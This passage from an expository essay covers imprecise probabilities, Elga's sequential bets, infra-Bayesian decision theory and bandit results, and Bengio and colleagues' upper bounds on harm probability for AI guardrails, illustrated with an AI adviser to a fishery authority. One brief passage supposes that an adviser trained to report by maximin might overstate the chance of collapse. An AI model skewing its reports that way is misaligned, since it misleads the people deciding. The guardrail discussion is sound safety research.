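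Excluding 0 and 1 themselves doesn't help, because the set still contains probabilities arbitrarily close to them. But evidence can move even a very wide range if its endpoints are a fixed distance from 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of repeated survey results, each independent of the others and three times as likely if collapse is coming as if it isn't.

| Starting range | After one survey | After three surveys | After ten surveys |
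|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.75 to 0.98 | Above 0.999 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.003 to above 0.999 | 0.03 to above 0.999 | 0.98 to above 0.999 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Walley accepts the last row as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, and notes that ranges nearly as wide as 0 to 1 can still lead to useful conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues instead that a range from 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief. Either way, the adviser has to exclude some extreme probabilities before it has seen any evidence, and the table shows that exactly where it sets the limits can affect its reports for years.

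Another proposal is to drop distributions that made the evidence very improbable. Suppose the survey result had a probability of 0.6 if collapse was coming and 0.2 if not. A distribution that initially gave collapse a probability of *p* gave the result a probability of 0.2 + 0.4*p*. If the adviser drops every distribution that gave the result less than half of the highest figure, 0.6, it drops those with *p* below 0.25. The range for collapse then moves from between 0 and 1 to between 0.5 and 1. With a cut-off of one third, the adviser drops nothing and the range stays between 0 and 1. The rule can overcome inertia, but the new range can depend more on the cut-off than on the survey.

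An adviser with this problem would report "0 to 100 percent" every year, no matter how many surveys the authority paid for. The authority can check for the problem in advance by asking the adviser what evidence would move each end of the range. If no realistic survey would, the adviser should say so in the first report.

### Elga's two bets

Imprecise credences also cause trouble when people make several choices in a row. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose credence in rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. They know that they will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that their opinion about the rain won't change in between. They care only about money, and each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

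| Choice | Gain if it rains | Gain if it stays dry | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −$10 | $15 | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Taking both bets earns $5 whatever the weather. But bet A has a negative expected gain at the high end of the person's range of probabilities for rain, and bet B has one at the low end, so a person who considers each bet separately may refuse both. Maximality permits refusing both, and maximin requires it. A person with a single credence would take at least one, because bet A is worth taking at any probability of rain below 0.6 and bet B at any above 0.4.

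Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have precise credences. The range from 0.1 to 0.8 is only an example, since other stakes would produce the same result for any other range. The argument relies on the premise that refusing both bets is irrational, and Elga supports that premise only by inviting readers to imagine the case vividly.

One department of the authority might consider a project that pays off if the fishery survives, while another considers a project that pays off if it collapses. Each department could reject its project as too uncertain, even though the two together guarantee a gain. If the adviser knows about both projects, it should report on the combination as well as on each project separately.

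### Planning ahead and changing one's mind

A person who bets according to the midpoint of the range, 0.45, would take both bets. But they would also put a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

Alternatively, refusing bet A might narrow a person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, and they would then take bet B. But they would have changed their opinion without learning anything about the weather. In Elga's example, someone who couldn't decide between a rain poncho and a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

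Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield partly defend such changes in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*. They judge a state of belief by the guesses it allows when someone must choose between two statements. Moving from a range to a single credence within it only removes some of the permitted guesses, and the person didn't consider the remaining guesses any less likely to be true than the ones removed, so accuracy gives no reason to avoid the move. Accuracy does give a reason to avoid moving from a single credence to a range, because that permits guesses the person considered less likely to be true before the move.

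The argument covers moves to a single number, not to a narrower range, and Builes and colleagues accept that many people will find even those moves unintuitive. The practice would make an adviser's reports misleading. If the adviser lowered the top of its range from 0.6 to 0.3 because the authority had started building the full barrier, the authority would think new evidence supported its decision.

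A person could also keep the same range but plan, on refusing bet A, to take bet B, and then do so. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who is choosing whether to take bet B. She could refuse it if she had never been offered bet A, but the plan requires her to accept it if she has already refused bet A, even though its possible gains and losses are the same in both cases. Elga objects similarly to the idea that each refusal is rational but the pair of refusals is not, because Sally's earlier choice would still limit what she could do even though it no longer affects anything she cares about.

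Some philosophers, known as resolute choice theorists, answer that people who keep to their plans do better overall. That argument is a reasonable basis for a public body's rules, since contractors and residents rely on its commitments. The argument is less convincing for Sally, who by assumption cares only about money.

Foresight solves the problem for maximin without a commitment. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that a maximin chooser who correctly predicts their own later choices will take at least one of the bets. With a probability range of 0.1 to 0.8, someone who has accepted bet A will also take bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst expectation of −$5. Someone who has refused A will also refuse B, whose worst expectation is −$7.50, and end up with nothing. A person who knows this at the start therefore accepts A.

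According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged in an erratum that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets. But Chandler also proves that a person who follows maximality or E-admissibility may still refuse both, even if they look ahead. These rules can permit either response to bet B, so the person may be unable to predict what they will do. An authority whose board changes every few years may also be unable to predict its later choices, whichever rule it uses.

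Sarah Moss, another philosopher, thinks refusing both bets is sometimes rational. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, describes Moss's example of someone deciding whether their elderly mother would be happier living with them or with a sister in a distant city. One day they expect her to live with them, and refuse to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. The next morning they have second thoughts, without any new evidence, and refuse to trade 5,000 air miles for six bus tickets. Accepting both trades would have left them one ticket better off, but Moss thinks they have changed their mind in a familiar and rational way.

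On this view, a person with an imprecise credence must identify with one precise credence within the range whenever they act, but may identify with a different one later. People can't usually switch within a few seconds, so refusing both of Elga's bets in quick succession would normally still be irrational. The theory's drawbacks are that it permits some avoidable losses and doesn't specify which credence to identify with.

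Lennertz suggests that identifying with a credence means accepting it as a premise for some purpose, without necessarily believing it. A builder, for example, might plan a budget around the top of each subcontractor's price range. An authority could similarly adopt a working figure for the chance of collapse and use it for a group of linked decisions. That would keep the authority from refusing a pair of projects that together guarantee a gain, as long as everyone remembered that the figure was a planning assumption and not the adviser's finding.

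### How maximin can overturn an earlier plan

Foresight has a worse effect when information arrives between the plan and the action. Suppose the authority can lengthen next year's fishing season. The longer season is worth 60 points if spawning was high and −40 if it was low, and leaving the season alone is worth 0. The authority will see the gauge before the change takes effect. If *x* is again the probability that the wiring is correct, the decision tree is:

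- The gauge reads "high" (probability 0.5).
  - Lengthen the season: 100*x* − 40.
  - Leave it alone: 0.
- The gauge reads "low" (probability 0.5).
  - Lengthen the season: 60 − 100*x*.
  - Leave it alone: 0.

Before it sees the gauge, the authority can evaluate each complete plan.

| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen whatever the reading | 10 | 10 |
| Lengthen only if it reads "high" | 50*x* − 20 | −20 |
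| Lengthen only if it reads "low" | 30 − 50*x* | −20 |
| Never lengthen | 0 | 0 |

Before the gauge is read, maximin favours the plan of lengthening the season whatever the reading. But if the gauge reads "high", the lowest expected utility of lengthening is −40, at *x* = 0, so maximin favours leaving the season alone. The same happens if it reads "low", with the lowest value at *x* = 1. The authority therefore drops its plan either way and ends up with 0, although the plan had an expected utility of 10 under every distribution in its original set.

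Before the reading, uncertainty about the wiring makes no difference, because the effects of *x* in the two branches cancel out. After the reading, the authority considers only one branch, and it uses a different worst case in each. Economists call such reversals dynamic inconsistency. An authority using maximality could drop the plan but would not have to, because both options would still be permissible.

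One remedy is to commit to the plan, for example by signing the order before anyone looks at the gauge. This keeps the 10 points, but it isn't always possible. If the authority only promises itself to follow the plan, it must later choose an option that its own rule ranks lower.

An authority that can't commit to a plan can foresee that it will change its mind after seeing the gauge. It would therefore be willing to give up almost 10 points to decide without seeing it, a choice it would have difficulty explaining to the public. Chandler notes that the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld criticized maximin for this tendency to put a negative value on free information. By contrast, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximizes expected utility with precise credences.

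Economists have also restored consistency by enlarging the credal set until it is "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of the probabilities for each reading with the probabilities that might follow it. The authority would then allow one value of *x* after a "high" reading and an unrelated value after a "low" one. Even before the reading, the probability of high spawning would range from 0 to 1, so maximin would reject the longer season from the start. The authority would no longer change its mind, but only because it had discarded the only thing it knew, that high and low spawning were equally likely.

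Finally, the authority could update in a way that still counts what its plan would have achieved if the gauge had given the other reading. It would then average the two branches for each value of *x*, as before, and lengthening the season would still be worth 10. The infra-Bayesian update, which the next section explains, stores this kind of information in the belief state.

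## Infra-Bayesian decision theory

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world it can't fully describe. It combines credal sets and maximin expected utility with an update rule that prevents reversals like the one in the fishing-season example. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, published its foundations in 2020. Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that they wanted to repair a weakness in the theory of Bayesian learning.

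### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the world might work, and gives each a prior probability. Realizability is the assumption that the true description is on the list. If it is, and its prior probability is above 0, the learner's predictions eventually match what happens. The Bayesian bounds on harm in the next section depend on this assumption too.

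*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses coin flips to show what can happen when none of a Bayesian learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner assumes that every flip is independent and has the same unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) on the next flip. If the flips actually alternate between heads and tails, this estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but matches the overall share of heads. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads and so on), the estimate never settles. It is 0.67 after 31 flips, just before 32 tails in a row, and 0.34 after those tails, just before 64 heads.

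A designer could add that pattern to the list, but can't add every pattern. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since they can only use hypotheses simple enough for them to compute. The world includes the agent itself and may include other agents just as capable. An adviser that forecasts fish stocks would have to predict fishing fleets, some of which might use AI systems to predict the adviser.

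Two learners who try to model each other face the grain of truth problem. In Kosoy and Pathak's version (*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, 2026), Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some known class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may itself fall outside it, so at least one player could face an opponent they had ruled out.

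A reader of Gelb's article objected that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis without being able to compute its predictions. Suppose a function takes any network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are very hard to compute in general. But the learner can ask about a network of ten points with every pair connected, where the first function gives 10 and the second gives 1, and so learn which one it has. A reply below the article calls such cases contrived. Someone would have to write down a class of hypotheses that an agent can feasibly learn and that includes an exact description of the universe. This answer is convincing for an adviser on open-ended plans, though realizability is still a reasonable assumption for dice.

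### A rule for half of a sequence

Suppose every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0, while a process too complex for the learner to model produces the odd-numbered bits. The coin-flip learner treats all positions alike, so if half of the odd-numbered bits are 0, it will end up giving 0 a probability of 0.75 at every position, even though the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include the rule for the even bits and leave the rest open. This hypothesis is the credal set of all distributions over sequences in which every even-numbered bit is 0. A ticket that is worth 1 point if bit 100 is 0 then has a lower expectation of 1. The same ticket on bit 101 has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1. Diffractor describes an earlier result about a forecaster with a possibly infinite list of such partial rules. The forecaster's predictions come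 to respect every rule on the list that the real sequence obeys.

A Bayesian could instead add the hypothesis that the even bits are 0 and the odd bits are fair coin flips. That would predict the even bits correctly, but assigning probability 1/2 to each odd bit can lead to losses if someone who knows more chooses the bets.

In Gelb's example, Bob assigns a probability of 1/2 to "yes" on each of two questions. Omega, who knows the true answers and can predict Bob's, chooses which question to ask. Bob can decline to bet, or he can answer and win 1.1 points if right or lose 1 if wrong. He expects to gain 0.05 points per round by answering. But he has only a 1/4 chance of being right about both questions, so 3/4 of the time Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 0.475 points per round.

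Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set containing every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Her worst-case expectation is negative whatever answers she plans to give, so she declines to bet.

Bob loses because he assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers. A Bayesian doesn't have to assume this, and one who considered the possibility of a trap would stop betting after enough losses. Ingrid's caution means that she misses out on 0.05 points per round if Omega chooses at random. Answering by tossing a coin that Omega can't predict would earn 0.05 either way. But Diffractor's theory doesn't assume that such a coin is available, because a real random number generator may be biased or insecure.

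### Planning for the worst environment

The full theory covers agents that both predict and act. A policy is a plan for what to do after every possible series of observations. The authority's policy might be to build the smaller barrier, survey the young fish every five years, and enlarge the barrier if they are plentiful. An environment assigns a probability to each observation, based on what has happened so far and what the agent has done.

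In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis is a set *H* of environments. The agent chooses the policy *π* with the highest value of

min E(*U* | *π*, *e*), over all environments *e* in *H*,

where *U* is the utility of the whole history. This is maximin expected utility applied to entire plans. Diffractor calls the imaginary opponent who picks the environment "Murphy". No such opponent has to exist, so the agent may do better than the minimum. If the true environment is in *H*, its expected utility can't be lower.

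### An update that remembers the other branch

Sets of environments aren't enough once the agent starts to learn, as Diffractor shows with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It might be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In Copy, the reward is 1 if the agent's word matches the coin and 0 if it doesn't. In Reverse Heads, the reward is 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

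| Policy | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Maximin favours always saying "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so maximin no longer gives the agent a reason to follow its plan.

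An infra-Bayesian agent also tracks what its plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails. Tails had a probability of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The agent multiplies what it can still earn by 0.5, the probability of heads, and adds the contribution from tails.

| Word after the coin lands heads | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
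| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The worst cases are the same as before the coin landed, and the agent says "tails" as planned.

The theory stores this information by adding two numbers to each probability distribution *μ*. The scale *λ* records how much weight the distribution still carries, and the offset *b* records the value already settled on other branches. In the notation of Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the resulting object is an affine measure, or a-measure, which gives a plan with utility *f* the value

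*a*(*f*) = *λ*E*_μ*(*f*) + *b*.

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets certain technical conditions, and a plan's value is the lowest *a*(*f*) in the set. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, the infradistribution is equivalent to an ordinary credal set. If it also contains just one distribution, the agent maximizes expected utility.

When the agent observes an event *L*, each a-measure changes as follows:

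(*λμ*, *b*) → (*λμL*, *b* + *λ*E*_μ*((1 − *L*)*g*)).

Here *L* equals 1 in histories where the event happened and 0 elsewhere, so *μL* keeps only the histories that are still possible. The function *g* gives the utility of each history under the agent's plan. The second term therefore adds the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out. The agent then applies the same shift and rescaling to all the values, so that a guaranteed utility of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed utility of 1 is worth 1. This leaves the ranking of plans unchanged, and with only one distribution the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

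The scale matters when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. In another of Diffractor's examples, one distribution gave it a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Suppose a bold option is now worth 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second, a safe option is worth 0.2 under both, and the branches that didn't happen were worth 0.5. If the agent updates each distribution separately, maximin favours the safe option, whose worst case is 0.2 compared with 0. With scales and offsets, the bold option is worth 0.75 and 0.495 under the two distributions, and the safe option is worth 0.35 and 0.497. Maximin then favours the bold option, whose worst case is 0.495 compared with 0.35. Under the second distribution, the choice of plan can now change the value by at most 0.01. This rule avoids the arbitrary cut-off that the earlier proposal needed to drop such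 distributions.

The same update solves the authority's problem with the gauge. After a "high" reading, lengthening the season is still worth 10 points, because the offset includes what the plan would have earned after a "low" reading. Leaving the season unchanged is worth only the offset, which can be as low as −20, so the authority keeps to its plan.

Some people will find this hard to accept, because once the gauge has read "high", the longer season might have an expected loss of 40 points, and the gain that makes up for it would have come only with a different reading. Elga's objection about Sally applies here too. The rule never makes an agent abandon its best plan or pay to avoid free information, but that may not satisfy fishers who ask why this season is longer.

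### What counts as learning

Let *V* be the highest worst-case expected utility that an agent could achieve if it knew hypothesis *H* was true. The regret of a policy under *H* is *V* minus the policy's worst-case expected utility under *H*. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting makes the average regret per decision approach 0 under every hypothesis in the class as the number of decisions grows.

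The agent doesn't have to identify the true environment. That environment may belong to several hypotheses at once, and the guarantee then holds for each, so in the long run the agent does about as well as the most useful of them allows. For example, if the agent scores a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and a true hypothesis specifies only the even bits, it will eventually earn the points for those bits, however strange the odd bits are.

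The agent can also give the hypotheses ordinary prior probabilities and maximize the average of their worst-case values, weighted by those probabilities. It will then learn any countable learnable class, provided it gives every hypothesis in the class a probability above 0.

Learning may be impossible when mistakes are permanent. Suppose building the full barrier would ruin the estuary under one hypothesis, and not building it would ruin the estuary under another. The authority can't find out which is true without risking ruin, so no policy has low regret under both. Ordinary Bayesian learners have the same problem. Regret guarantees are therefore more relevant to a catch limit the authority sets every year than to a barrier it builds once.

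### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proves a guarantee for bandit problems. In each of *N* rounds, an agent chooses an option, called an arm, sees an outcome and receives a reward. Each arm has a fixed probability distribution in the standard stochastic version, but Kosoy instead gives each arm a fixed credal set, which the agent doesn't know. An adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set, and its pick can depend on everything that has happened so far.

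In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights every day. On average, residents make a fixed number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The agent can learn the total but not the split, so it looks for settings that keep waiting times low under the worst split.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the outcomes so far. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome lets it narrow the set substantially. The agent is thus optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what will happen if it is. Without the optimism, it might never try an arm that could be better.

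Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the algorithm's expected regret is at most

(*R*/*S*) × *D*² × *W*^(5/6) × √*N* + *D*²*C*.

*D* is the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, *W* is the number of independent constraints that a hypothesis puts on the average outcome, and *C* is the range of the rewards. *R* depends on the size of the hypotheses' parameters. *S* is small when a hypothesis's constraints only just touch the region of possible outcomes. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, which may be infinite. Because the main term grows with √*N*, playing 100 times as many rounds cuts the bound on regret per round to about a tenth.

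The factor in front of √*N* can be very large. In another example, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month and can't predict one of the three symptoms. Kosoy calculates that *S* = 1, *D* = 10, *W* = 5 and *R* is at most 12, which makes the factor about 4,600. If monthly rewards range from 0 to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss for the first 21 million months, even before including any omitted constants. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee useful results within a patient's lifetime, though real performance could be far better than the bound.

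The theorem also requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly, like the total number of trips. A range of 0.1 to 0.6 for the chance of collapse doesn't meet this requirement because it is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple problems in which each hypothesis is an inequality on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

### Which problems a computer can solve

Kosoy's analysis ignored computing time. Kosoy and Pathak, who call these problems robust bandits, found a special case that can be solved efficiently. In this case the reward is linear, and the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, meaning all points within some distance of a centre. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, which is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors.

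The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that represents the average outcomes it considers possible for each arm. It scores each arm by its worst outcome, with a penalty term that makes outcomes far outside the ellipsoid count for less, as variational preferences do for implausible distributions. It then plays the arm with the best score. If the average result falls too far outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again, which happens only about log *T* times.

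In a simpler version, the learner waited for a fixed number of rounds before checking the average, and its regret grew as *T*^(2/3). Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √*T*. Working from the researchers' notes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve it unless P = NP. These changes include letting the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes), letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), and allowing slightly more complicated constraints. In all these cases, even an agent that knew the true hypothesis couldn't efficiently find the arm with the best guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding that arm is easy but learning is still hard.

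These results are not a concern for an authority choosing between three barriers, because standard methods work well when there are few arms. They matter more if a plan combines many adjustable settings, such as the positions and closing times of dozens of gates.

### Experiments with small agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first working reinforcement learning agent based on infradistributions and tested it on several small problems. Given a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandit problems, as it should.

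In their next test, the chance of a reward could change at every step, staying between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At any step, arm 2's chance can be at most 0.3 below arm 1's, while arm 1's can be as much as 0.5 below arm 2's. The Bayesian agents in the comparison had each put all their belief on one pair of extreme chances, such as 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and some of them chose arm 1. The researchers point out that a Bayesian with an even spread of belief would also have chosen arm 2, so the test mainly shows the danger of a badly chosen prior. The infra-Bayesian agent would also keep choosing arm 2 however often arm 1 gave more reward, because past rewards provide no information about the next step.

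The experiments also included environments that respond to the agent's policy, much as fishers who trust a published forecast may change how much they catch. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the open box. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor was more than 55 percent accurate, which is when doing so has the higher expected payoff. It already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

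Diffractor represents such problems with a separate environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent departs from the expected policy, it receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana. Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so Murphy always picks an environment in which the prediction is correct. The trick could be criticized for building in the answer by hand, but Diffractor later wrote that it was no longer a hack and followed directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

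The most informative experiment involves a trap. One arm gives 1 point with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, unlike a "safe" one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The reported regrets imply that this chance is 1 percent per pull and that each run lasts 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents had a prior of either 0.99 or 0.01 that it was. The "greedy" Bayesian always chose the arm with the higher expected reward. The other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and plays the arm that is best under that hypothesis.

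| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
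| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior, but it avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused. In mostly safe worlds, it lost nearly as much as it could without hitting a trap, because it chose the worse arm in almost every round. Evidence that an arm gave high rewards was also evidence that it would be the trapped arm in a risky world.

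Whether the agent is too cautious therefore depends on how common traps are. If we treat the median losses as typical, the infra-Bayesian agent does better on average than the greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 when more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky. An authority that is confident the share is lower should prefer the Bayesian. Someone who can't say whether it is 1 percent or 20 percent has a better reason to accept the infra-Bayesian agent's caution.

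### Where the sets come from

People supplied the hypotheses in all these experiments. In the trap experiment, the agent's hypotheses included two kinds of world and always placed a trap on the better-paying arm. If the trap had been on the worse-paying arm, the agent's caution would have led it to choose that arm.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. At least one of the agent's hypotheses must contain the true environment, although none has to describe it completely. A large enough set will always contain the truth, but its guarantee may be worthless. If the chance of collapse could be anywhere from 0 to 1, for example, maximin would lead the authority to build nothing. A narrower set gives a stronger guarantee, but only if it contains the truth. Whoever studies the fishery has to choose the set, because the mathematics only shows what follows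 from each one.

The experiments also use a much simpler system than a large AI model. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles a small number of hypotheses and outcomes, and its decisions don't change the state of the world for later rounds. It stores its infradistribution as an explicit list of a-measures. Developers can't read such a list out of a language model, and the experiments give no evidence that ordinary training would produce one. Appel and Kosoy have proved regret bounds for a broader class of problems, including some reinforcement learning with a small number of states, but without efficient algorithms.

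### What an adviser could report

Infra-Bayesianism describes an agent that makes its own decisions, whereas the adviser leaves decisions to the authority. Some parts of the theory would still be useful in a report.

| Part of the theory | What the adviser could tell the authority |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Which regularities it relies on, and what it can't predict |
| Lower expectation of a policy | The lowest expected utility the plan can have if the hypothesis is true |
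| Worst-case environment | The circumstances in which the plan does that badly |
| Scale | How probable each distribution had made the evidence |
| Offset | Nothing about the fishery, because it depends on the authority's utilities and plans |
| Regret bound | How performance should improve over many similar decisions |

The hypothesis may be the most useful of these. An adviser might know that young fish die off when the water is too warm in spring, but have no way to predict spring temperatures 30 years from now. The authority would learn more from a report of both facts than from a range for collapse alone, and could ask a climate scientist about the temperatures.

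Offsets would be misleading in a report. After the gauge reads "high", the infra-Bayesian calculation gives lengthening the season a value of 10 points. An authority that saw only this figure would take it as a forecast for the coming season, but the expected utility of lengthening the season now ranges from −40 to 60. Two authorities with the same evidence could also have different offsets because they had made different plans for a "low" reading. The adviser should therefore report the ordinary updated range. If the authority wants to keep to a plan later, it can record the plan and the reasons for it at the time.

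Developers should also be careful about training an adviser to choose its reports by maximin. Such an adviser might overstate the chance of collapse because the worst outcome it considers is that an authority takes the danger too lightly.

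## Reporting an upper bound on the probability of harm

An adviser can be cautious without misleading the authority if it labels its figure as a worst case. It could report the highest probability of harm that any credible theory gives, rather than an average over the theories it considers. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate such a figure for use in a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm is above a threshold. An adviser could put the same figure in a report and leave the decision to people.

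They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. Averaging the members' harm probabilities is like letting them vote, and the correct member might lose. Using the highest probability that any member gives is safer because the correct member's figure can't be above it. But real theories differ in how well they fit the data, so the guardrail also needs a way to select the ones credible enough to count.

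### The average and the simplest bound

The system is a Bayesian learner like those in the previous section, except that each of its theories also assigns a probability to a yes-or-no event called harm. Bayes' rule combines a theory's prior probability with the data to give its posterior probability, which measures how credible the theory now is.

Suppose the authority has to dredge the estuary before it builds either barrier. The possible harm is that dredging stirs up pollution and kills the oyster beds. The adviser has three theories about the sediment.

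| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Polluted in patches | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Heavily polluted | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to an average probability of harm of 0.134. If the authority rejects any action with a figure above 0.2, it would allow the dredging based on this average. But there is a 30 percent chance that the sediment is polluted, in which case the probability of harm is at least 0.30.

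The simplest bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product. Here that theory is patchy pollution and the bound is 0.30, so the authority would not dredge.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this figure eventually becomes a true upper bound if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The proof also assumes that the list of theories is countable, that no two theories make identical predictions, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior above 0. With enough data, the true theory then has the highest posterior. After that, another theory can have an equal or higher product of posterior and probability of harm only if it assigns harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does.

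The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the sediment is heavily polluted, the true probability of harm is 0.90, and the reported 0.30 is far too low. The guarantee would take effect only after further samples had made heavy pollution the leading theory.

### Choosing the credible theories

Data are rarely independent in practice. One year's fish stocks affect the next year's, and an agent's actions affect what it observes. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues instead use the fact that the true theory's posterior has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the prior is 1/3, for example, there is at most a 5 percent chance that the posterior ever falls below 1/60.

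They explain this by comparing 1 divided by the true theory's posterior to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of rising twentyfold, people could profit on average by buying the stock and waiting for the rise.

It follows directly that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is no more than the highest product divided by (δ × the true theory's prior). In the dredging example, with δ = 0.05 and a prior of 1/3, the bound is 0.075/0.0167, or 4.5, which is correct but useless because no probability exceeds 1.

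A better bound uses a credible set. The adviser ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action and at every date. The table assumes that each sediment theory started with a prior of 1/3.

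| α | Theories in the credible set | Reported bound | Guaranteed probability that the bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | All three | 0.90 | About 95 percent |
| 0.1 | Clean, patchy | 0.30 | About 70 percent |
| 0.3 | Clean | 0.02 | About 10 percent |

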